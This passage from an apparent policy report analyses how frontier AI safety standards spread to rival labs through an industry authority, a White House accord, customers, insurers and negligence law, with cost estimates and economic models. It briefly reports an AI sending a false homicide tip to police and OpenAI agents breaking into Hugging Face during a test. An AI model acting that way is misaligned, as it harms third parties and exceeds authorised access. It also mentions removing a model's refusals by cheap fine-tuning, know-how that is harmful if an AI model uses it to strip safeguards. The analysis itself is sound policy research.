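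Some of the people being considered helped create the practices that the authority would standardise. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, the nonprofit whose approach Anthropic followed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Another was Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. For chief executive or chair, the group had discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and two former White House technology officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. It had not yet approached all of the candidates.

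The comparison with FINRA leaves out the legal backing that makes FINRA effective. Under federal law, nearly every firm must join FINRA to trade securities for the public, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. An AI developer could ignore the labs' planned authority and keep selling. By late September, the planners had not said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

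Brookings makes the same point about international finance, arguing that a standard is only a suggestion if compliance is voluntary. Countries follow the Financial Action Task Force's anti-money-laundering standards because it can blacklist them, and banks follow the Basel Committee's capital rules because national regulators enforce them.

The planned coverage does not fit the strategic explanation well. If the first round applies only to the founders, it raises their costs but not their rivals'. In the two-firm example, a leader that takes a precaution by itself earns 642 instead of 711. The founders may expect the standards to spread later, hope to prevent stricter regulation, or think the tests are worth the money. But they would also influence the thresholds that determine which rivals the standards cover next, and that could be valuable.

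Other industries have faced this sort of influence. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about climate standards, calls on standards bodies to disclose who funds them, stop any one interest from dominating, and keep industry out of the selection of non-industry representatives. An authority that three labs design, staff and largely fund would have trouble meeting the last condition.

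The three companies do not appear to have launched the authority by early December. In the meantime, they had signed a different agreement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (part of SpaceX), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. Trump posted the text, which is under 400 words, on his social media site.

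The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four steps at length. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure that they don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. It must assign an internal team to check that these controls work. It must also bring in an independent "auditor or evaluator" to check them. Finally, a committee of independent board members must oversee the whole arrangement.

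Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines for these steps. The White House published them that evening in a statement on one of its X accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the statement, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists all the deadlines.

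| Step in the accord | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

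The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the accord, they check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a lab with weak controls that work as designed could pass. California's law has a similar gap, because it holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves.

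The accord also doesn't say who is qualified to be an auditor, and two people in the audit business soon complained about this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm, Schellman, issued Anthropic's ISO certificate. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor wants rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both may be right, but they also sell audits, and strict rules would raise their cheaper competitors' costs.

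The labs' planned authority could fill this gap, since one of its jobs would be to certify auditors. Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which didn't found the authority, have now promised to hire auditors. If the authority's certificate became the usual sign of a competent auditor, its standards could end up applying to these companies too. Nobody has announced a link between their promises and the certificate, and any of the three could hire an auditor who doesn't have one.

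The voluntary accord on AI standards has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies may still face pressure to comply. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The task force responded that reporting and fixing such incidents was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*).

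A company that breaks a public promise may also face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission's chairman helps lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). This risk gives the signatories some reason to keep their promise, but it doesn't apply to Microsoft, Amazon or anyone else who never made it.

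Zuckerberg reportedly suggested the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it (Stan, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026). Meta had refused to sign the European code, and Zuckerberg had helped to stop the plan for a federal regulator. The accord is less demanding than either would have been. This history doesn't fit the picture of a careful lab imposing its methods on careless rivals. The accord may instead be an example of a reluctant company proposing a standard it can easily meet before others set a stricter one. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of what the accord calls for, or had promised to.

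Even so, a mild agreement can become the basis for a law. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" eventually. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) likewise says that the companies that made commitments to it that year intended them to last only until regulations covered the same issues.

### Customers

Large companies send software suppliers long questionnaires before buying. Most of the questions used to be about data security and privacy, but many buyers now ask about AI as well. A supplier that gives the wrong answer may lose the sale. Few buyers have the expertise to design their own tests, so they tend to ask whether the supplier follows a published standard. A certificate of compliance lets the supplier answer dozens of questions at once.

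Companies pass these demands on to their suppliers. A bank that has to explain its use of AI to its regulator will ask its software supplier for evidence, and the supplier will ask the lab whose model it uses. A voluntary standard can also become a condition of doing business. Microsoft's supplier rules, for example, have called for ISO/IEC 42001 certification from some companies that provide it with AI systems.

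Governments can do the same through their contracts. The best-documented case of customers turning a published AI practice into a requirement is M-26-04, a December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office on how federal agencies should buy large language models. It requires agencies to ask the seller for an acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to give feedback, and a model card, system card or similar summary. Researchers at Google had proposed model cards in 2019, and the leading labs were already publishing them before the memorandum.

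It is a modest one, though. The memorandum carries out an executive order against political bias in AI, so its purpose has little to do with catastrophic risk. It requires agencies to obtain a card but sets no level of safety that the card must show, so a competitor can comply by writing a document.

Customers also have little reason to demand safeguards against harm to third parties, and a powerful customer may object to them. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

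A rival that refuses to meet a buyer's standard loses only that buyer and can still sell to consumers and less demanding businesses. It can also offer a certified version to customers who ask for one and leave its other products unchanged, so the standard raises its costs on only part of its sales. Developers of open-weight models may have no contract with the people who download their models.

### Insurers

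An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careful policyholders less, refuse to cover careless ones, or require a particular precaution. Because liability insurance pays for harm to outsiders, insurers care about that harm, unlike most customers.

Insurers can adopt a security practice quickly. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, cyber insurers began to demand multifactor authentication, which requires users to give a second proof of identity besides a password. They also checked what customers told them about using it. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy, arguing that its customer, the electronics manufacturer International Control Services, had overstated its use of multifactor authentication. The two sides agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed.

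Insurers have also helped write standards. In the 1890s American fire insurers, worried about electric wiring, paid for a laboratory to test it. This became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on electrical goods. Shops, building inspectors and insurers came to expect the mark, though no general federal law requires it.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, is trying to repeat this with AI agents. One of its founders, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic. The company publishes a standard, AIUC-1, that covers security, safety, reliability and other risks and draws on public sources such as NIST's risk guidance and the EU's AI Act. A business that sells AI agents can have an auditor check them against the standard, and passing helps it get insurance. This is the clearest case in AI of an underwriter writing safety rules, but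 the company's main customers are businesses that build products on frontier models. There seems to be no documented case of an insurer requiring one frontier lab to adopt another's published method.

Many insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. Such exclusions do not spread safety methods, because a customer with no cover for AI cannot lower its premium by taking more precautions. To have any influence, insurers would have to sell the cover back with conditions attached.

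Frontier labs are especially hard to insure because insurers set prices using past claims, and there are few for harm from frontier models. The largest possible losses may also be more than the industry can pay. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, far less than it might need, and had considered setting aside its own money instead. A rich lab can do this if it dislikes an insurer's conditions, but a small one may have to accept them if its customers or investors insist on insurance. Insurers' conditions therefore probably put more pressure on start-ups than on the leading labs' main rivals.

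### Courts and the custom of an industry

A person injured by a company's carelessness can sue it for negligence. To decide whether the company took reasonable care, the court considers the usual practice in the industry. Under American law, ignoring a precaution that others commonly take is evidence of negligence and following common practice is evidence of care, but neither is conclusive.

*Trimarco v. Klein*, which New York's highest court decided in 1982, shows how a company's failure to follow a common practice can count against it in court. A tenant was badly cut when the glass door of a bathtub enclosure broke. No law required the landlord to replace the old glass, but landlords had commonly been using safety glass for years. The court held that a jury could rely on this custom to find the landlord negligent, even though the landlord had never agreed to follow it. The court still ordered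 a new trial because of an error over other evidence.

The opposite problem arises when nobody in an industry takes enough care. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast warnings of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owner could point out that only one tug line supplied radios.

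The appeal court found against the owner anyway in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it would have kept the tugs in port.

Under the *T.J. Hooper* ruling, a lab can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors are equally careless, so taking all four steps in the White House accord would be evidence of care but not a complete defence. A court can also expect a lab to use a safety method before the method is common. One tug line with radios was enough to show that radios were practical, and one lab with a published method might be enough to show that the method is practical.

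Hand later gave a rough formula for deciding when a precaution is reasonable, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, the probability in the formula is the amount by which the risk falls. Suppose a test would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.6%, which makes it worth $2 million a year. If each lab had to develop the test for itself at a cost of $5 million a year, a lab could reasonably do without it. If one lab then publishes the test and others can run it for $1 million a year, the risk is the same, but a lab that doesn't run the test is now negligent under the formula.

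Publication can raise the legal standard for everyone by making the method cheaper. It also makes it hard for a rival to claim ignorance of the method. This legal route fits the strategic explanation better than the other routes because it requires neither a vote nor the rival's consent. But the lower cost that makes the rival liable also limits what it has to pay to comply, so the leader's gain may be small.

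A lab that publishes a strict policy takes on a legal risk it would avoid by publishing nothing. If it then fails to follow the policy, an injured person may be able to use the policy as evidence against it. Courts often allow a company's internal rules as evidence of what it thought was reasonable, although many won't treat a breach of those rules as negligence in itself.

No court appears to have used one lab's published safety method to judge another lab's conduct. Duball describes the nearest recent case, a class action in San Francisco over a security test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating a California law against unauthorised access to computers, and argue that it can't escape responsibility by saying the agents acted on their own. This claim depends on a statute, not on what other labs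 do. But Duball also cites a report that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months earlier, and in a negligence case such warnings would help to show that the company knew about the danger.

Of the four routes, only negligence law can impose a standard on a rival that has not agreed to it, has no customers who demand it and carries no insurance. But negligence law has serious limits. Somebody must suffer harm and show that the missing precaution would have prevented it, which is hard if a criminal misused a model that thousands of people had downloaded. The developer may be in a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce. Many cases also end in a settlement, which compensates the victim but leaves other developers without a ruling on what precautions were required.

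## Which rivals pay, and whether the public is safer

A common safety standard costs some rivals much more than others. Debates about AI rules often fail to distinguish three kinds of rival. A careless rival could take a precaution but doesn't. A small rival has few sales over which to spread a fixed cost. An open-weight rival can't control what people do with its model's parameters, or weights, once they have downloaded them.

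A company can be in one of these groups without being in the others. Cohere, a Canadian developer, is much smaller than the leading labs and releases open-weight models, but neither fact shows how careful it is. Many large companies also favour open release. In July 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia published an open letter supporting open-weight models. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google signed it; Anthropic was the main exception.

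### What each kind of rival pays for

A standard costs a careless rival most when it requires real work, such as testing a model, fixing the problems found, monitoring how people use it or delaying its release. The leader already does this work, so the standard adds little to its costs.

Paperwork is less of a burden. Under California's SB 53, a developer can meet its duty to publish a report on each model by including the required information in a system card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York allows the same, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The leaders therefore have little new to write. A careless rival has to start producing these reports, but it can keep them cheap by running few tests and setting lenient thresholds.

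A careless rival might also promise more than it does. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The National Law Review puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. By comparison, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that training programmes for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each.

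A small rival pays more per customer than a large lab for anything with a fixed cost, such as writing a framework, reviewing it every year or running an anonymous channel for staff to report dangers. A careful small company pays as much for these as a careless one. Small companies may also have to hire consultants for work that a large lab's own staff do. Reviewing California's privacy rules in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) notes that officials assumed an average wage of $56 an hour for risk assessments, while cybersecurity consultants charge about $148.

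An open-weight rival has the most trouble meeting requirements that apply after release. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious accounts and ban users. These safeguards sit outside the model, so anyone running their own copy of an open-weight model can leave them out.

Other safeguards are part of the model, but people with the weights can remove some of them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training can undo this. In 2023 Gade and colleagues removed most of the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to reverse, because someone has to find the missing material and train the model on it, though a user can sometimes supply it in a prompt instead. The developer also can't recall released weights after discovering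 a problem.

A rule requiring developers to monitor all use of their models would therefore in effect ban open release. A rule requiring tests before release would cost an open-weight developer about as much as any other developer, though it would have to test the model with the removable safeguards switched off. An open-weight developer spends less than the leaders on protecting weights from theft, since it plans to give the weights away.

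| Kind of rival | Requirements that cost it more than the leader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Tests, fixes, monitoring, delayed releases | The leader already pays for these |
| Small | Frameworks, reports, audits, legal advice | The cost is mostly fixed, and the company has fewer customers |
| Open-weight | Monitoring, filters, bans on users, withdrawing a model | The developer has no control over copies |

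The strategic explanation applies mainly to careless rivals, because they have to catch up. But a standard that is mostly paperwork would burden small rivals more, including careful ones.

### Estimates of compliance costs

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for frontier models is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. It studied the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which it considered the strictest version under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need an outside evaluation, technical documents, a quality management system, and five extra staff for at least three months to run internal tests. It then compared the cost of compliance with the investment needed to build the model, including chip purchases.

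| Training compute, in operations | Investment per model | Compliance cost per model | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| About 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Investment rises about 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the cost of compliance less than doubles. On these figures, the rule costs smaller developers more relative to their investment, as expected of a mostly fixed cost, but it is cheap for all of them.

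The estimate probably understates the cost for a careless rival. The Future Society assumed that every affected company already had a team attacking its models to find weaknesses, and counted only the extra staff it would need. It also left out safeguards that companies already used, such as training models to filter harmful speech. A company without these would have to pay for them too. The estimate doesn't appear to cover lost sales from a delayed release or the computing power for monitoring, either of which could cost far more than five salaries.

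The percentages also depend on which training cost is used. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at about $100 million. The Future Society's figure, which includes buying all the chips, is 20 times as high. Compliance would cost about 1.5% of the $100 million figure. The Future Society described its numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations, and it was arguing for stricter rules.

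Other estimates of the AI Act's costs look much higher, but they mostly concern products built for particular uses. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 for some systems, and up to 17% of development costs. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's statistical office expected a "high-risk" system, such as one for screening job applicants, to cost about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards. Such costs could put a start-up with a small product out of business, but they are a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

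Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful AI models report to it every quarter. According to Rinehart, the department expected up to 15 companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on this, or 333 hours each. Even at the $100 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, that is only about $33,000 per company. Three industry groups called the department's estimate far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company, which wasn't a frontier developer, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

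Neither side had measured anything. Rinehart notes that federal auditors examined 200 official paperwork estimates in 2018 and found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year burden as compliance officers would. Their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, which mostly confirms that the figure is uncertain.

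### What thresholds change

Laws can spare small rivals by applying only to companies above a certain size. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that in California and New York the heaviest duties fall only on large developers. A company that can pay for 10^26 operations of training is not small in the ordinary sense, but the $500 million revenue threshold exempts some of these companies from the heaviest duties.

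The drawback is that revenue doesn't measure danger. A start-up with wealthy investors and almost no sales could train a model as capable as the leaders' without having to write a framework. The threshold also counts all of a company's revenue, not just its income from AI, as Out of Control's *More on SB 53* points out. A retailer with a side project in frontier AI would therefore face heavier duties than a specialist lab with $400 million in sales.

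A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports this concern about both the computing and the revenue limits. If The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million is roughly right, the reason is weak, because that cost is about 0.3% of $500 million in revenue and few companies would turn away customers to save that much. The reason would be much stronger under a law that could delay releases.

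Computing thresholds reach smaller companies as training gets cheaper. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* counted fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10^25 operations in early 2025. But according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a developer could spend single-digit millions of dollars in 2026 to replicate a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. If a model's cost fell to €10 million while compliance still cost €1 million, compliance would rise to 10% of the model's cost.

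David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, predicts that Anthropic's draft bill will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and Sacks says the leading models now use about 100 times that much computing power (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He is probably right that coverage would grow, since more companies pass a fixed limit every year. Raising the limit regularly or adding a revenue threshold would deal with most of the problem.

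CSIS notes that European Union regulators can designate a model that poses a systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold. According to the think tank interface, the transparency chapter of the European code exempts free and open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk.

### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The best evidence on how a costly technology rule affects competition comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It made handling personal data more expensive and legally riskier. Many websites rely on outside vendors to place advertisements and measure traffic, and researchers could see which vendors each site used before and after enforcement began.

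Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy and Market Concentration*, 2023) followed more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites cut their use of vendors for EU visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that used personal data, and from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook. In a 2020 draft, Johnson and colleagues also found that sites facing larger potential penalties dropped more vendors.

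The overall changes disappeared by the end of 2018, but Johnson and colleagues found that the effect persisted among advertising vendors, the group regulators examined most closely. The law may therefore have caused a lasting shift only where companies expected enforcement.

In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and reached a similar result. Most vendors lost market share while Google gained. Websites that served only people outside the EU also cut their connections to vendors, although the law didn't apply to them.

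Studies of other markets are less clear. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) measured concentration among the companies that track people through mobile apps, using an index that is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market of many small firms. Between 2017 and 2020, the index rose from 0.112 to 0.115 when every app counted equally, and fell from 0.071 to 0.067 when popular apps counted for more. Both changes are tiny, and comparing two dates can't separate the law's effect from other changes over the period. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that small websites were vulnerable, but the effect on visits didn't shrink steadily as sites got larger. The pattern by size also doesn't establish a cause.

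Johnson and colleagues suggested in a 2020 presentation that a privacy law might favour large firms because they have more resources for compliance, benefit from economies of scale, and may win customers because their products are better. None of these advantages requires large firms to be more careful. AI customers who feared liability could likewise choose a famous lab over a careful small one.

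GDPR is an imperfect guide to the effects of frontier AI laws because it applied to a vast number of companies, many of them tiny, while the AI laws cover a handful. It is better evidence of what would happen if the AI laws had no thresholds. The GDPR studies also measured market shares and visits, but not whether privacy improved enough to justify the change.

No published study appears to report what labs have actually spent to comply with frontier AI rules, or how the rules have affected prices, market shares or the number of new developers. California's law has been in force for less than a year, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for frontier models only since August, and New York's law hasn't taken effect yet.

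### When the cost is worth paying

A rival's higher costs aren't necessarily bad for the public. If the rival was saving money by exposing outsiders to danger, a safety rule is meant to make it pay for precautions.

The two-firm example can show when such a rule is worthwhile. Suppose the leader already takes the precaution, so its unit cost is 22 while the rival's is 20. A rule then requires the rival to take it too, using the leader's published method. This raises the rival's unit cost by 6 and the price from 47.3 to 49.3. Consumers lose 103, the rival loses 203 and the leader gains 105, so the market as a whole loses 201.

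Suppose each unit the rival sold without the precaution did 10 worth of harm to outsiders. The rival sold 27.3 units before the rule, for a total harm of 273. If the rule removes all of that harm, society gains 72 after subtracting the market's loss of 201. The rule breaks even only if the harm is at least 7.3 per unit. If the product did no harm, society loses the full 201.

The leader's profit rises by 105 in each of these cases. Whether the rule benefits the public depends on how much harm it removes, which is the quantity people know least about in AI.

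Publishing the method improves the result for everyone except the leader. The table shows the effect of the rule in two hypothetical cases. If the leader had kept the method secret, compliance would have added 10 to the rival's cost. If publication had helped the rival more, compliance would have added only 3.

| Rival's added unit cost | Consumers | Rival | Leader | Market as a whole | Harm per unit at which the rule breaks even |
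|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −170 | −320 | +180 | −310 | 11.3 |
| 6 | −103 | −203 | +105 | −201 | 7.3 |
| 3 | −52 | −105 | +52 | −106 | 3.9 |

With a harm of 10 per unit, the rule is worth having only once the leader publishes its method. A leader that publishes to burden its rivals can therefore still do some good. However, it has a reason to publish just enough to get the rule passed and to withhold the know-how that would make compliance cheap.

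### Standards that remove little risk

The calculations so far assume that the rule removes all of the harm. If it removed only half of the harm from each unit, it would prevent 157 of harm, and society would lose 44 overall. At a harm of 10 per unit, the rule has to remove about 69% of the harm from each unit to break even. If the rule instead made the rival spend 6 per unit on something useless, the only harm prevented would be the 40 from the four units the rival no longer sold, and society would lose 161 overall.

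A standard can also achieve the right result through a needlessly expensive method. Suppose the rival could remove the harm its own way for 3 per unit, but the rule requires the leader's method, which costs the rival 6. People are no safer, the market loses an extra 95 and the leader gains an extra 54. This is a real risk because a leader's published method is often the easiest text for a regulator to copy. Regulators can reduce the risk by specifying the result and letting each company choose its method, provided they can measure the result.

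Checking is hard when evaluators have little reason to look closely. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied this problem in *Both Eyes Open*, before the labs had published their frameworks. They modelled regulatory markets, a 2019 proposal in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must show they meet them by hiring licensed private regulators, which compete for the work. The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act closely resemble these regulators.

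In the model, each regulator decides whether to pay for good tests, and the companies see its choice before deciding how careful to be. An unsafe company develops AI faster, so it usually beats a safe one to market. A good regulator slows down any unsafe company it catches.

Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay regulators. The first is a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. This fails because when a regulator invests in good tests, companies behave safely and the regulator earns no bounty. It then stops investing, and companies become careless again. The second is to pay every regulator but take the money back if it misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught. This works as long as the payment covers the extra cost of good tests and the government can discover what the regulators missed.

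A flat fee doesn't encourage quality either, because a regulator keeps more of it by doing poor work. The auditors in the White House accord are in roughly this position, since the company hires them and the accord doesn't penalise them for missing a problem. Bova and colleagues also warn that very generous payments or very effective regulators can slow companies down when the risk is low. Their model has 50 companies that learn by copying successful ones. That doesn't describe a few frontier labs with large legal departments well, so the model is mostly useful for explaining the incentives.

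### Standards that come too early

An early standard may lock in a weak method and discourage better ones. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, that acting too soon risks entrenching ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see the law as a partial answer because it makes companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

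How much society loses by adopting a standard early depends on whether the standard can be changed later. Suppose the harm is 30 per unit, and the only available standard removes half of it. Adopting that standard makes society better off by 269 a year. A better standard that removes all the harm at the same cost to the rival would make it better off by 619 a year.

Keeping the weak standard for ten years yields about 2,690. If regulators wait two years for the better one, they get about 4,950 over the same decade. Adopting the weak standard at once and replacing it after two years yields the most, about 5,490. Waiting makes sense only if the weak standard would be hard to replace and the better one arrives within about five and a half years.

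Companies that have paid to meet a standard may resist replacing it, and so may a leader whose own method is the standard. A law that requires regular review reduces this problem. SB 53 also reduces it by letting labs revise their own frameworks, although this also lets them remove promises that turn out to be inconvenient.

### Rivals beyond the reach of the rule

A rule may move business to companies that don't have to follow it, many of them abroad. BetaKit reports that open-weight models from Chinese developers are surging in popularity, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, says that such models are eroding the big American labs' commercial advantage. An American state can fine a company that does business there, but it has little power over a foreign developer whose model people simply download.

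Suppose a third firm, exempt from the rule, joins the two-firm market with a unit cost of 20 and a harm of 10 per unit. When the rule adds 6 to the rival's cost, the rival sells 4.5 fewer units and the outside firm sells 1.5 more. The rule still removes 190 of the 410 in total harm, and the market loses 131, so society gains 59. The leak to the outside firm is small in this case because most of the rival's customers stay, move to the leader or stop buying.

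The example assumes that every unit causes the same harm, which may be badly wrong for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for a model without safeguards. If all such users moved to the outside firm, the rule would prevent none of the harm they cause, and the market would still lose 131. A standard that makes three American labs refuse dangerous requests does much less good if a free model of similar ability will answer them.

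If the danger is an accident in which a model behaves badly while its own developer is using it, a safety rule still protects people from that developer whatever foreign companies do. Leakage therefore weakens rules on testing a lab's internal use of its models less than it weakens rules on refusing customers.

A rule can also influence companies that it doesn't cover. In the study by Peukert and colleagues, websites with no European visitors also cut their connections to vendors. Brookings argues that SB 53 effectively sets a national standard because most major AI companies operate in California. Foreign developers can also adopt a published safety method without any law requiring it. They will more readily adopt a test that also improves their products than a safeguard that only adds to their costs.

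### Shared standards in a race

The two-firm example leaves out speed. AI labs compete on price and also race to reach new capabilities first, and a safety standard may change how fast they move. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this kind of race.

Three labs divide their computing power among serving customers, making their models more capable, and researching safety. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. Slowing down gives labs more time for safety research before models become very powerful.

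Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole race and asks how much one more month of delay must reduce it before a lab will accept the delay:

required reduction = labs × discount rate + value of a head start × (labs − 1) × prize share

Suppose there are three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a head start worth 7.5% a month, and a prize that makes up half of what is at stake. A lab deciding alone would then accept another month of delay only if it reduced the danger by about 8.3%. If one rule set the pace for all three labs, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough. This is because a common delay doesn't change any lab's place in the race, and because the rule would be based on the danger to all three labs, while a lab deciding alone counts only a third of the danger it adds.

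The closest match to a shared safety standard is a rule that requires every lab to use a certain share of its computing power for safety research.

| Share for safety research | Share labs choose for capability research | Risk of catastrophe when labs race | Risk if a common rule also sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

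The standard reduces the risk, but the labs respond by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit. Publishing a useful safety method has a similar effect if it makes every lab's safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their original pace, but because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. Gan concludes that the White House accord can lower the risk but won't slow the race.

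In the model, rules that drive a company out can reduce the risk. With two labs instead of three, each puts only 11% of its computing power into capability research, and the risk falls from 75% to 53%. Relying on this argument is dangerous because any dominant lab could use it to justify removing its competitors. The model also ignores prices and customers, and a rival's exit raises prices in the two-firm and three-firm examples.

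One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule binding all three labs would. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. This supports the labs' complaint that they can't achieve much alone, whether or not they also hope to burden their rivals.

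Publishing capability findings has a very different effect from publishing safety methods. If every lab published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the common pace on their own. Releasing open weights doesn't achieve this, because labs release models after a delay and keep other research private. Publishing the findings would also let foreign rivals use them.

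The percentages in Gan's model describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the model's other settings so that labs would race at the assumed speed. If the risk starts at 25%, a common rule on pace cuts it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If it starts below about 12%, labs in the model don't race at that speed, whatever value is assigned to a head start. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those cover futures without such a fast race, so they should be lower than the risk in this scenario. The finding that labs give back part of a safety gain by speeding up also depends on their being free to do so, which they wouldn't be if a standard made them finish their tests before moving on.

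## Is it regulatory capture?

A safety rule can both protect the public and enrich the lab that asked for it. Many critics focus on the profit and accuse the labs of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain.

### Stigler's trucks and Yandle's bootleggers

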